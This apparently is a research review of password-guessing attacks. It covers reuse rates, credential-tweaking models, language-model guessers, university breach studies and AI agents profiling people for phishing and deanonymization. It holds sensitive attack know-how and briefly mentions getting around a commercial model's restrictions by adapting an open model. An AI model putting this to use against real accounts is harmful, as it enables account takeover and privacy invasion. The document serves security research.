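An old password helps an attacker far more than personal facts do. In tests on leaked data, an attacker with one of a person's old passwords could guess their password on another site within ten tries for about 43% of ordinary users. In two-thirds of those cases, the two passwords were identical, so the first guess worked. Success rates on real university accounts were much lower, and the attacks recorded at universities mostly tried leaked logins unchanged.

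### How often people reuse passwords

*The Tangled Web of Password Reuse* (Das, Bonneau and colleagues, 2014) matched leaked accounts from different websites by email address and found 6,077 people with passwords from at least two sites. It estimated that 43% to 51% of users reuse a password; the lower figure comes from the leaks. Later estimates vary widely. Li and Wang cite a range of 20% to 59% for exact reuse. Researchers at Virginia Tech examined 28.8 million users of 107 services and found that just over half reused a password or changed one slightly, according to Dark Reading's *More Than Half of Users Reuse Passwords*.

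Part of this spread comes from what researchers count. An earlier study cited by Das and colleagues followed half a million people for three months and found that the average user had 6.5 passwords, each shared across 3.9 sites, which makes about 25 accounts per person. If the passwords are spread evenly, an attacker who knows the password to one account can open about three of the other 24. So nearly everyone may reuse passwords even though a leaked password has only a 12% chance of opening one particular other account. The 12% matters to an attacker who wants Mira's shop account, whereas one who would accept any of her accounts can expect to open about three.

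The measured reuse rate also depends on how researchers match accounts. In *Beyond Credential Stuffing*, Pal, Daniel and colleagues (2019) got three reuse rates from one compilation of 1.4 billion leaked logins. Matching by full email address gave zero, because whoever compiled the leak had deleted repeated pairs of address and password. Matching by the part of the address before the @ sign gave 30%, but probably mixed up strangers with the same username. Their preferred method also required the addresses to have a password in common, and it gave 40%. This avoids many false matches but favors people who reuse passwords, so 40% may be too high.

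The deleted duplicates probably explain a puzzling result in *Pass2Edit*, which reports that 27% to 64% of Chinese users reuse a password exactly, compared with 5% to 20% of English-speaking users. The 5% comes from the same compilation that Pal's team used. The other English figures all involve 000Webhost, the web host whose users probably know more about passwords than most people. When Li and Wang compared LinkedIn with MathWay, an English-language education site, 32% of the password pairs were identical, about the same as in most of their Chinese comparisons. The gap may therefore be due mostly to the websites rather than the users' language.

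Hashed passwords introduce another error, because researchers can compare only the ones they crack. *Actual password reuse between two breached web sites with hashed passwords* (2011) summarizes a comparison of the news site Gawker with the security forum Rootkit. Among 161 people whose passwords were cracked on both sites, 76% had used the same one on both. But another 123 people had only one of their two passwords cracked, which means the two were different. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 49%, even with close variants included.

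### Guessing the variants

When the old password fails, an attacker can try variants of it. Das and colleagues built the first program to do this across sites. Within 100 attempts, it guessed 30% of the passwords that differed from the old one, compared with 14% for a standard guessing program that did not use the old password.

Newer models are trained on millions of password pairs. Like the models that use personal facts, they try the most probable guesses first, but they base the probabilities on the old password. Pal and colleagues' Pass2Path predicts the whole series of edits that turns one password into the other. Pass2Edit predicts one edit at a time, basing each prediction on the partly edited password. PointerGuess (Xiu and Wang, 2024) predicts, character by character, whether to copy from the old password or generate something new. Li and Wang's KNNGuess also looks up similar cases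 from its training data.

The table shows success within 100 guesses. In cells with two figures, the first is for ordinary users and the second is for users labeled security-savvy, who are mostly customers of 000Webhost.

| Model | Reported, identical pairs excluded | Reported, identical pairs included | 2026 retest, identical pairs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass2Path (2019) | 13.1% (all users) | 46.7% (all users) | 15.28% / 6.04% |
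| Pass2Edit (2023) | 24.18% / 11.68% | 47.81% / 27.42% | 23.46% / 9.67% |
| PointerGuess (2024) | 25.21% / 12.34% | 48.30% / 28.42% | 22.12% / 8.58% |
| KNNGuess (2026) | 25.40% / 10.26% | 47.10% / 26.61% | 25.40% / 10.26% |

The last column compares the four models directly, because Li and Wang ran them all on the same data. The reported figures come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the models. Li and Wang also retested the 2016 method by Wang and colleagues, which guessed 20.92% of ordinary users' passwords, so ten years of research raised the success rate by about 4.5 percentage points. Li and Wang built the winning model themselves, so an independent retest would be useful.

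When identical password pairs are included, the models perform almost equally, because most of their success comes from trying the old password unchanged, which needs no model. That first guess succeeded for about 29% of the ordinary users' pairs in Li and Wang's tests. The next nine guesses raised the total to 43%, the following 90 to 47%, and another 900 to 51%. A service that cut its limit from 100 attempts to ten would therefore stop fewer than one in ten of the attacks that succeed within 100 guesses.

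Guesses based on personal facts alone succeed much less often than guesses based on an old password. The earlier estimates for ten guesses from facts alone were about 15% on a Chinese shopping site and 3% on two English-language sites, one of them 000Webhost. With an old password and ten guesses, KNNGuess found 23% of the passwords in the security-savvy group. The comparison is rough because the tests used different samples of people, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain all of it.

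A second old password helps mainly by giving the attacker another chance at an exact match. In Xiu and Wang's test on a mixture of leaks, which included cases where an old password was identical to the target, one old password gave a success rate of 50% or 48% within 100 guesses, depending on which one they used, and both together gave 61%. When they excluded the identical cases, the better of the two gave 15.0% and both gave 15.6%. The second password therefore did little to help the model guess new passwords.

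An attacker who knows an old password loses that advantage in a long offline attack. Pal and colleagues found that their model cracked six times as many passwords as an untargeted attack within ten guesses, excluding pairs where the old and new passwords were identical. Based on the trend in their results, they expected the untargeted attack to overtake the model at around 100,000 guesses.

Models that guess variants of leaked passwords can run on modest hardware. PointerGuess takes up 2.26 megabytes, and Li and Wang ran all their models on one workstation with a single graphics card. An attacker who already has the leaked passwords can produce variants for many people without an agent.

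### The University of Chicago study

Leaked data can show whether two old passwords match, but not whether a leaked password still works. Nisenoff, Golla and colleagues (2023), in *A Two-Decade Retrospective Analysis of a University's Vulnerability to Attacks*, tested this on real accounts at the University of Chicago, which has kept a hash of every password since late 2002 to stop people from going back to old ones.

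The researchers searched for about 225,000 usernames in more than 450 breaches of individual services and 12 compilations of breaches. They looked for each person's university email address, the same username at another email provider, and the same username on sites that do not use email addresses to log in. They cracked some of the hashed passwords, generated variants with four existing methods, and discarded guesses that no version of the university's password rules would have allowed. For comparison, they tried common passwords on every account, including some adapted to refer to the university.

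In July 2022 the university's security staff checked the guesses against the stored hashes. They told the researchers which guesses were right but not whose passwords they were, and made people change any password still in use.

The researchers guessed 14,161 passwords. Of these, 12,247 came from reuse and 1,979 from the list of common passwords, with 65 in both groups. They found at least one password for 32.0% of the 14,328 accounts whose university address appeared in a leak. For accounts with any kind of match, including a username that might belong to someone else, the rate was 6.5%. Common passwords worked on 0.7% of accounts.

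The 32.0% counts an account as guessed if a guess matched any password from the previous twenty years, even one no longer in use. The researchers also faced no login limit and made an average of about 700 guesses for each account matched by university address. Only 3,618 of the passwords guessed from reuse were still in use, which is 2.3% of the accounts with any match.

About 97% of those 3,618 accounts belonged to alumni or to people with no current connection to the university. The researchers guessed the current password of only 0.1% of employees, 0.2% of faculty and 0.3% of students. The university had recently required all three groups to use a second factor. The alumni accounts still have some value to an attacker, because they forward email and give access to tax and academic records.

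Exact copies of leaked passwords made up 54.7% of the correct guesses from reuse, and variants made up the rest. Better models again helped only modestly. Pass2Path, together with the unchanged leaked passwords, found 86.4% of the passwords that any of the four methods found. A fixed set of rules that comes with ordinary password-cracking software found 75.2%. The researchers think two older rule-based methods might have beaten Pass2Path if their guesses had been in the best order.

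Reused passwords that were guessed had stayed in use for a median of 6.2 years, and people had chosen most of the exposed reused passwords before the leak became public. After LinkedIn's 2012 breach, it took seven and a half years for half of the affected university passwords to change. Forcing people to change a password does not always stop them from reusing one. In a small survey of people whose passwords the researchers had guessed, nine of the 27 who had to choose a new password said they had reused another one exactly.

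### Why real accounts are harder to guess

Pal and colleagues tested the same model in the laboratory and on real accounts at Cornell University, which provides the most direct comparison between the two. They worked with the university's security office on 15,776 active accounts whose addresses appeared in the leaked compilation.

| Guesses allowed | Pass2Path on leaked data, identical pairs excluded | Pass2Path on Cornell accounts |
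|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| 1,000 | 15.8% | 8.4% |

The success rate at Cornell was a third of the laboratory rate at ten guesses and about half at 1,000. Pal's team attribute the gap to the model fitting public leaks too closely, as Cornell's passwords differed from the leaked ones. The older method by Wang and colleagues did worse, succeeding 2.6% of the time within 1,000 guesses, partly because Pal's team had no simple way to adapt it to Cornell's password rules.

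The gap would be much wider if exact reuse were included. In the laboratory, the unchanged old password opened about 40% of accounts. At Cornell it opened only 22 accounts, or 0.1%, because the university used an outside service to help prevent credential stuffing. An attacker at Cornell therefore had to rely almost entirely on variants, but an attacker at a site without such protection could start by trying unchanged passwords.

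Password rules help protect accounts even without screening. More than half of the leaked passwords that Nisenoff and colleagues collected met none of the rules the university had ever had, so no one there could have used them unchanged. The number of accounts the researchers could guess also began to fall at about the time the university raised the minimum length from eight characters to 12. Success rates at a shop that accepts six-character passwords would probably be closer to the laboratory rates.

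The laboratory tests also include only people with at least two leaked passwords, and Pal and colleagues warn that leaked passwords may be weaker than average. In a test on real accounts, the password being guessed need not have leaked.

On the other hand, real attackers may have leaks that researchers lack, and may know about a breach years before anyone else does. Nisenoff and colleagues cracked only about a third of the hashes that nobody had already cracked publicly, and a better-equipped attacker could probably crack more. Universities are also unusual in keeping accounts open for decades. The real rates could therefore be higher or lower than the measured ones, but the results at Cornell and Chicago are a better guide to a well-run institution than the 47% from the laboratory.

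### What attackers did with old passwords

The Chicago records also show which of these weaknesses attackers appear to have used. When security staff saw suspicious activity on an account, they locked it, made the owner choose a new password and logged the date. Nisenoff and colleagues compared these dates with the passwords they had guessed. Among passwords identical to a leaked one, 42.4% were linked to an apparent compromise, compared with 11.3% of variants.

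The speed and size of some incidents suggest automation. *Measuring the Risk Password Reuse Poses for a University* (Nisenoff, Golla and Ur, 2023) reports that on September 30, 2019, university staff found suspicious activity on 134 accounts whose passwords the researchers later guessed. All 134 appeared in data from a breach at Chegg, a homework-help company with 40 million subscribers. Have I Been Pwned, a public service that lists breaches, had added Chegg about six weeks earlier. A similar batch of 115 accounts followed in June 2020, one week after the service added a breach at the blogging site LiveJournal.

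In 60.7% of the apparent compromises, the leak contained both the person's university address and their exact password in readable form, so an attacker with that data would not have needed to guess. But this figure covers only accounts whose passwords the researchers could guess, almost always from leaks, so it doesn't show what share of all compromises at the university began with a leaked password. The staff's checks also probably missed some compromises.

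*Araña* (Islam, Bohuk and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in more than 34 million login requests recorded as they happened at two large universities, over seven months at one and three months at the other. The researchers grouped the requests by internet address and day, removed those that looked harmless, used software to cluster similar ones, and then inspected the clusters by hand. They identified 29 clusters of attacks, in which the attackers had entered the correct password for 1,157 users. The universities count such an account as compromised even if a second factor then kept the attacker out, so attackers may have gotten into fewer accounts.

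Most of the large attacks tried about one password per person. In one, a single computer sent about one request a minute on 15 days over two months. It tried 8,192 usernames and found correct passwords for 501 of them (6%). It used an old email login that had no second factor and no limit on attempts. Other attackers spread their requests over hundreds of IP addresses, so each sent only a few.

Islam and colleagues found no clear case of credential tweaking. In two clusters, about 70% of the passwords were close variants of ones known to have leaked for the same person. The researchers think these attackers were replaying a leak that the researchers did not have, rather than tweaking known passwords, because they tried only one or two passwords per person. Some attackers did concentrate on individuals. One campaign tried an average of 25 passwords on each of 127 people, but most were popular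 passwords, and only two were correct. The researchers could not tell from their data whether any guess contained a birthday or a pet's name.

One result from the same study fits the reuse view less well. The researchers looked at the last successful login before each report of a compromised account. At one university, only 2% of these logins used a username and password known to have leaked together, and 19% used a variant of a leaked password. If the attackers made those logins, leaked passwords would explain a minority of the compromises. But many of the logins may have been the owners' own, and the researchers doubt that the last login reliably shows when an attack took place.

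Industry figures cover many more organizations but are less informative about reuse. *Pass2Edit* cites Verizon's 2022 report on data breaches, which attributed over 80% of breaches from basic web application attacks to stolen credentials. It also cites IBM's report from the same year, in which compromised credentials were the most common starting point for a breach, at 19% of cases. The percentages probably differ mostly because Verizon's covers one type of attack and IBM's covers all breaches.

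Neither percentage measures credential stuffing. *Pass2Edit* treats Verizon's stolen credentials as evidence of credential stuffing, but criminals also steal passwords through phishing and malicious software, and those passwords work even if their owners never reused them. Both reports also predate the spread of language model agents, so they describe what attackers could already do without them.

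### How far this supports the reuse view

The reuse view is right that a leaked password is the better starting point. In both university studies, attackers mostly used leaked passwords as they were, even though researchers had published a method in 2014 for guessing variants of them. If attackers mostly ignored that cheap improvement, they may also be slow to pay for an agent's research while plain credential stuffing still works.

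At the earlier figures of $200 per opened account and $2 per person, an agent must raise the share of accounts opened by at least one percentage point over stuffing and simple variants to pay for itself. Personal facts might do that for people without a usable leaked password, but the figures for facts alone do not show how much facts add when the attacker already has such a password.

The reuse view is weaker on how many accounts an attacker can match to a leaked password. Only 6% of the Chicago usernames had a readable leaked password attached to the university address. Another figure, 69%, counts usernames with some possible match, but many of these matches belonged to other people. A shop where customers log in with their personal email address is easier for the attacker, because the same address is likely to appear in other sites' leaks.

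Finding the right person's old password therefore takes research. Leaked passwords attached to a university address yielded about 310 correct guesses per 1,000. Those attached to the same username at another email provider yielded about three per 1,000, but there were 2.7 million of them, so they produced more correct guesses in total (7,463 compared with 5,653). An agent that could tell which private addresses belonged to which university members could discard most of the wrong passwords and stay within a login limit.

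This would help most at services that allow leaked passwords. At a service like Cornell's, which blocks nearly all exact copies, even with a perfect match the attacker would have to guess variants, and would succeed about 3% of the time within ten attempts.

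## Do language models guess passwords better than earlier methods?

Language models trained on leaked passwords guess better than earlier methods, typically by a few percentage points. There is no good evidence yet that a general model such as ChatGPT guesses well when simply asked to. Published tests of this used very small models or scored the answers too loosely, and there appears to be no public test of a leading 2026 model guessing real passwords.

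### Training a model on passwords and simply asking one

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it can produce a password the same way. Suppose a password *w* consists of the characters *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c<sub>n</sub>*, counting the end of the password as a final character. With *f* again standing for the facts about the person, the model estimates the password's probability as

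$$\Pr(w \mid f) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(c_i \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1}, f)$$

Suppose a model is given Mira's name and birth year. It assigns a 10% chance that her password starts with "mira", a 25% chance that "1988" comes next, and an 80% chance that the password ends there. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance that her password is "mira1988".

Researchers were guessing passwords with models that predict one character after another before chatbots existed. In the benchmark by Corrias and colleagues, which tests untargeted guessing on eight leaked datasets, these models beat other kinds of password generator. They included PassGPT, which uses the same design as the general language model GPT-2, and a simpler neural network from 2016. On average, the best generators also beat conventional cracking software, although that software was competitive on the smaller datasets.

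A model trained on leaked passwords and a general model that is only prompted get their probabilities from different data. The general model has learned from ordinary text, which includes many names, sports teams and published lists of bad passwords, but probably few examples of a particular person's details next to the password that person chose. Zou and colleagues argue that models like ChatGPT-4o lack the specialized knowledge needed to guess accurately. Training on leaked passwords supplies that knowledge, because the model can learn how often people use their birth year, not just that some do.

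An attacker can ask a general model for password guesses without preparation. A trained guesser is a separate program that someone has to build or obtain, and an agent would use it as a tool.

### PassLLM

Three months after Carlini and colleagues made their untested prediction about guessing passwords from personal facts, Zou and colleagues published a test of the idea. Their system, PassLLM, adapts existing language models to leaked passwords and works with several families of openly available models. They tested it on 11 leaked datasets, with four kinds of attacker.

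| What the attacker has | PassLLM's gain over the best earlier method |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 2.87% to 17.07% |
| Personal facts | 15.10% to 45.98% |
| Old passwords | 6.31% to 13.87% |
| Personal facts and old passwords | 13.44% to 36.14% |

Even in its best result with personal facts alone, 31.63% within 100 guesses, PassLLM missed more than two-thirds of ordinary users' passwords.

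The gain is smaller for an attacker who has only old passwords. One likely reason is that models such as Pass2Edit and PointerGuess had already made most of the easy improvements. Knowing a lot about language also does little to help a guesser work out which digit someone changed in an old password.

Language models' advantage in guessing from old passwords shrinks further for a real attacker, who also succeeds whenever someone has reused the old password unchanged. Suppose 29% of ordinary users have done so, as in the tests by Li and Wang, and an earlier model guesses 24% of the remaining passwords within 100 tries, for a total of 46.0%. A model that guesses 10% more of the changed passwords than the earlier model raises the total to 47.7%, or 17 more correct passwords per 1,000 people.

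For attackers with both an old password and personal facts, Zou and colleagues compared PassLLM with a rival that had the same information. The 13.44% to 36.14% improvement therefore measures how much better PassLLM uses that information. It doesn't answer the question, raised in the research on reuse, of how much personal facts add once the attacker has an old password.

### The gains in percentage points

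If a model guesses a share *s* of passwords and its relative gain over a rival is *g*, the rival guesses *s*/(1 + *g*), and the lead in percentage points is

$$\text{lead} = s - \frac{s}{1+g} = \frac{s\,g}{1+g}$$

For PassLLM with personal facts, the success rate *s* ranges from 12.54% to 31.63% and the relative gain *g* from 15.10% to 45.98%. The dataset with the highest success rate need not have the largest gain, so the ends of the two ranges can't be paired. If both ranges cover the same tests, the leads must fall between 1.6 and 10.0 percentage points, and they are probably well inside those limits.

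An exact conversion needs two success rates from the same test, which some studies of untargeted guessing provide. *PassGPT* (2023) introduced a language model trained only on leaked passwords. It guessed twice as many previously unseen passwords as methods based on generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates passwords and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) took GPT-2, which had already learned from ordinary web text, and trained it further on passwords. They tested it on about 2.4 million passwords that leaked in 2009.

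| Guesses | PassGPT | PassGPT+ | Relative gain | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.50% | 0.78% | 56% | 0.28 |
| 10 million | 4.25% | 5.66% | 33% | 1.41 |
| 100 million | 19.37% | 22.53% | 16% | 3.16 |

PassGPT+ has its largest relative gain where it adds the fewest passwords. At a million guesses, it finds 56% more passwords, which is fewer than three extra per 1,000. At 100 million, it finds 16% more, or about 32 extra per 1,000. Even specialists can easily make mistakes when converting between relative and absolute gains. Anand and colleagues write that PassGPT beat the adversarial method by roughly 20%, but their table shows that it guessed at least twice as many passwords at 100 million guesses.

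These results don't apply to guessing passwords on a login page. Anand and colleagues removed duplicates from the test set, so each guess can match at most one of the 2.4 million passwords, and a perfect list of 100 guesses would score 0.004%. With 100,000 guesses, a standard cracking program that applies fixed rules matched 0.092% of the passwords, slightly more than PassGPT+ at 0.085%.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a smaller advantage than Zou's team did for guesses based on personal facts. In *Targeted Password Guessing Using Neural Language Models*, they tested several widely used types of neural language model on leaked datasets. Their models did 18% to 40% better than an older method called TarPCFG, but only 1.4% to 4.6% better than RFGuess-PII, which uses classical machine learning rather than a language model. If RFGuess-PII guesses a quarter of passwords, a 4.6% improvement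 adds a little over one percentage point.

Language models' advantage over earlier methods depends a great deal on which method they are compared with. PassLLM's larger gains may also come from using bigger models already trained on ordinary text, or from differences in the data. Running PassLLM, Yang's models and RFGuess-PII on the same accounts would show which explanation is right. No one has done this yet, and the larger figures come only from the team that built PassLLM.

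### General models that are only asked

*When Intelligence Fails* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports the weakest results. The researchers made up 20,000 user profiles with a name, username, birth date, location, hobbies, favorite word and email address, and asked three language models with no training on passwords for ten likely passwords per person. The best model found 1.34% of the passwords within ten guesses, and the others found 0.64% and 0.57%. These figures ignore capital letters and symbols. When the researchers required an exact match, all three models scored zero.

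This is weak evidence about current models. Two of the three models have about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and the third is smaller. Models that small often fail to follow instructions. One of the three found 0.57% with its first guess and nothing more with the next nine, which suggests that it was repeating itself or not producing a list. The researchers also capped each answer at 50 to 80 tokens, or word fragments, which may have cut some lists short.

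Rehman and colleagues invented the people in their study and do not explain how they chose the passwords. If a program built each password from the person's profile by simple rules, a guesser that uses similar rules will do well, even if it would do poorly against real people's passwords.

The paper is also inconsistent. A rule-based method found 33.07% of passwords within ten guesses according to the text, but 21.9% according to the table. The text and the table list different sets of five conventional methods, and the conclusion names the wrong language model as the best. The language models probably did badly, since they are far behind in every version of the results, but the reported size of the gap is unreliable.

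Even less evidence supports the opposite conclusion, that ChatGPT can replace specialized guessers. In *Multilingual AI-Driven Password Strength Estimation with Similarity-Based Detection*, Palaniappan and He (2026) had ChatGPT write 19,998 passwords using English and Indian words. They report that these matched 99.92% of a set of leaked LinkedIn passwords, compared with 96.00% for 10,000 passwords from an older adversarial model.

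Palaniappan and He counted two passwords as a match if their Jaro similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, was above 0.5. By their formula, two eight-character passwords that share three characters, in the same order and in roughly the same places, score 0.58 and count as a match, though a login page would reject the guess. The test also gave ChatGPT about twice as many tries as its rival and did not compare either with random strings, which might also have matched a large share of the passwords. Their goal was a better password strength meter, where loose matches have some use, but the result is almost no evidence of how well language models guess passwords.

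In the study, ChatGPT limited how many passwords it would write and warned about fraudulent use. Attackers who rely on a commercial model have to deal with restrictions like these, but they can avoid them by adapting an openly available model.

General models have done better at judging passwords than at guessing them. *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025) tested whether several older models could tell strong passwords from weak ones, and found that they did this better when they had a fuller profile of the owner. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude, was 77% accurate, according to Help Net Security's *Social data puts user passwords at risk in unexpected ways*. This suggests that even these older models could connect a password with facts about its owner. But the models were shown the passwords, and recognizing "mira1988" as a poor choice for Mira doesn't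 require picking it out from thousands of other poor choices, as guessing it would.

The same study shows that measured success rates depend heavily on where the test passwords come from. The researchers had language models write 25,000 strong passwords based on the details of 100 volunteers, and a targeted guessing program found only 22 of them, or 0.09%. Rehman and colleagues' rule-based method found more than a fifth of the passwords in its own test. Both sets of passwords were artificial and drew on personal details, so neither rate measures how often real people's passwords would be guessed.

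A current leading model might do much better than the ones in these tests. It can draw on more information about how people in different countries write names and dates, and it can reliably produce ten different guesses in order. But it would still have to estimate how common each password habit is, which trained guessers learn from leaked passwords. The test suggested earlier, on consenting users' current passwords, could settle which guesses better if it gave such a model and a trained guesser the same facts and ten guesses each.

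### What general language ability adds

PassLLM is built on models pretrained on ordinary text, and it guesses passwords better than older methods. The pretraining may not be the reason, because PassLLM is also larger than its rivals, and the systems differ in how they are trained and how they search for guesses.

Anand and colleagues set out to isolate the effect of language knowledge, but their model, PassGPT+, differs from PassGPT in three ways. It starts from a model trained on ordinary text, while PassGPT was trained from scratch. It is also larger, with 117 million parameters instead of about 85 million, and went through the training passwords three times instead of once. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say how much each difference contributed. They also seem to have copied PassGPT's scores from earlier publications instead of running it on their own split of the data, and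 they ran their own model only once.

The researchers have better evidence that PassGPT+ learned general password habits and did not just memorize the 2009 leak. They tested it without further training on a comparable set of passwords from a 2020 collection, after removing every password that also appeared in the older leak. It guessed 17.72% of them within 100 million guesses, which is 79% of its original success rate. Some habits therefore lasted for eleven years, but a model with no knowledge of ordinary language might have learned them too.

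Not every recent kind of AI has this advantage. Anand and colleagues also built a diffusion model, which starts with a fully hidden password and fills in the characters over many steps, much as image generators produce pictures. It found 0.03% of passwords within ten million guesses, compared with 5.66% for PassGPT+. It was also much smaller and had not been trained on text beforehand, so a better diffusion model might close part of the gap.

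Li and Wang give another reason to doubt that a more modern design is enough. They used a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to guess variants of old passwords and found the results unsatisfactory. Letting it look up similar cases from its training data raised its success rate by 34% on average. Their transformer learned only from passwords, though, so the test doesn't show whether knowledge of ordinary language would have helped. It might in some cases, such as when a person replaces one animal's name with another, which can change many letters but little of the meaning.

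Another approach leaves the guesser unchanged and uses a second language model to improve its instructions. Mazin, Zorin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Prompt Evolution for Password Guessing*, tried this with a small, half-billion-parameter version of PassLLM. The attack was untargeted and offline, with 20,000 guesses. With its original instruction, the guesser found 2.02% of the test passwords. The researchers then had general language models rewrite the instruction about 100 times, keeping and building on the versions that worked best.

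| Model that rewrote the instruction | Best version | Average of all versions |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion parameters, run locally | 8.28% | 4.13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 7.58% | 3.79% |
| Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3 Flash together | 8.48% | 6.89% |

A fourfold improvement from rewording the instruction is surprising, especially since Zou and colleagues reported that wording hardly matters. Most of the gain probably reflects a poor starting point. The two larger models together got above 8% on their first attempt, and Mazin and colleagues attribute the improvement to an original instruction that gave little guidance. Better wording seems to have let the guesser use what it had already learned from leaked passwords.

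The best score is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best instruction by its score on the test passwords and then reported that same score. Some of the advantage may be luck that would disappear on new passwords. Luck cannot explain the whole gain, though, since the average version from the two larger models also did more than three times as well as the original.

The larger models improved the best result by only 0.20 percentage points over the locally run model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worse than the local model. The larger models' versions were better on average, but the researchers also used different search settings for them, so model size may not be the reason. None of these general models was used to guess passwords directly, so the study doesn't show how well a leading model could guess them.

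This study comes closer than the others to showing what an agent might contribute, because software improved the guesser without a person rewriting the instruction each time. However, every new version must be scored against a large set of known passwords, which an attacker can get from an old leak but not from Mira's login page. Mazin and colleagues did not test whether the gains carry over to guesses based on personal facts or old passwords.

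The cleanest way to measure how much language knowledge helps would be to train two copies of the same model on the same passwords for the same length of time, one already trained on ordinary text and the other starting from scratch. Giving each copy personal facts about the target and ten guesses would test the case that matters for personalized attacks. If the two scored about the same, attackers would have little reason to expect newer general models to guess better.

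### What a better guesser is worth to an attacker

If a service allows 100 guesses and every correct password opens the account, a lead of 1.6 to 10.0 percentage points is worth $3.20 to $20 per person on a $200 account. If only 40% of correct passwords open the account, the lead is worth about $1.30 to $8. The lead could be smaller at a service that allows ten guesses, which the headline figures for PassLLM do not cover.

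These amounts are significant compared with the $2 per person assumed earlier for an agent's research. But the uplift comes from the trained guesser, not from an agent, so an attacker who collects the facts by hand gets it too. The guesser also doesn't make collecting those facts any cheaper. Its main cost is building it once, which can be modest. Anand and colleagues trained PassGPT+ in 30 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

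A better guesser and an agent could still reinforce each other. Suppose research by hand costs $20 per person, and a new guesser raises the success rate from 6% to 8% on accounts worth $200 each, with every correct password opening the account. The new guesser cuts the attacker's average loss from $8 to $4 per person. If an agent does the same research for $2, the attack becomes profitable, making an average of $10 per person with the old guesser and $14 with the new one.

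## Can agents gather personal information and use it to obtain a password?

Agents can collect public facts about many people for a few cents per person, and emails personalized with those facts get more clicks than generic ones. It is much less clear whether the facts also help an attacker guess a password. No published test appears to have taken facts an agent found about a person and used them to try to guess a password that person actually chose.

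### How many people agents can profile

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had it profile 51 people recruited around universities. The profile was accurate and useful for 88% of them. For 8% the agent had the right person but found little, and for 4% (two people) it described someone else. The volunteers had stated their university and field when they signed up, which helped the agent tell them apart from others with the same name. An attacker who starts with only a name would probably misidentify more people.

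To estimate the labor saved, the researchers also profiled four people by hand. This took 23 minutes per person on average, and writing an email took another ten. The automated process cost about four cents per email and took no human time. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same experiment, so it adds no evidence about newer models.

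In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on 2024 models only the name of a university and asked them to list its computer science professors and find their contact details. Across ten universities, an agent built on GPT-4o named 570 professors correctly and found email addresses for 95.9% of them and phone numbers for 71.4%. One built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 612 correctly, and found email addresses for 94.6% and phone numbers for 62.4%. Claude was much less accurate without web access, listing 1,384 names of which only 795 were right.

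These rates are somewhat generous because the researchers asked for each contact detail five times and counted it as found if any answer was correct. An attacker who gets conflicting answers may not know which to believe. The study's estimate of about nine seconds and two cents per person comes from a simpler agent, which could read search results but not open the linked pages and was worse at finding phone numbers and office addresses.

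Professors are unusually easy to research because universities publish pages about them. In another part of the study, 60 volunteers judged emails that the models had written given only the volunteer's email address. Among academics, at most 12.1% said that no detail in an email matched them, but the figure reached 40.7% among people who worked elsewhere, even for emails written after a web search.

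The best figure for how often public information can be found about a target comes from a field experiment at a German university. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, searched for public information linked to the email addresses of 7,741 employees and found some for 51.8% of them. The employees had not volunteered or provided information about themselves beforehand. The 51.8% includes everyone with usable search results, whether or not the resulting profile was correct. Some profiles combined information about people with similar names, but the researchers do not report how many. Searching, profiling and writing took about 45 seconds and cost less than three cents per person.

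Czybik and colleagues ran small models on their own hardware, partly to protect the employees' privacy. In a small trial with consenting participants, ChatGPT produced better profiles. A better model could make fuller use of what is online, but it could not find information that isn't online, so it might still be unable to profile most of the missing half of the staff.

### What newer agents can do

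More recent models can work out who someone is from scattered clues. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected the comments of 338 people on the technology forum Hacker News and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. They then asked an agent with web access to name each person. It named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, for work that the researchers say could take a human investigator hours.

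These users were easier to identify than most people because all of them had openly linked their forum account to a professional profile before the researchers removed the link. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified 25% to 52%, and 72% to 90% of its answers were right. The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It appears to have identified nine of the scientists and misidentified two, but the researchers had to judge these matches themselves because they had no confirmed identities to check against.

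An attacker who has chosen a target has the opposite task of starting with a known name and finding the person's other accounts. Lermen and colleagues tested this with 987 professional profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, using language models in a fixed series of steps instead of an agent. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99% of accepted matches were correct, the method found the correct account for 45.1% of people, compared with 0.1% for an older matching method. Much of the improvement came from having a model reason about the most similar candidates, since similarity scores alone found 4.4%.

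This kind of matching might help an attacker discard leaked passwords that belong to strangers, which were common among the username matches at the University of Chicago. But the models had people's comments to compare, and a leaked login may contain only an address and a password. Every person in the test also had a matching account to find, which a real target often would not.

### Why the accuracy figures are hard to compare

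The studies above measure different things: whether a profile is useful, whether a phone number is correct, whether any information exists, and whether a name is right. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem across the wider field of open-source intelligence, which is information gathered from publicly available sources. Its review of 74 studies found no shared open benchmark. More than twenty of the studies named hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as a concern, but only one measured how often it happened in a complete open-source intelligence system. That study reported a rate of 4%, under favorable conditions that other researchers cannot reproduce.

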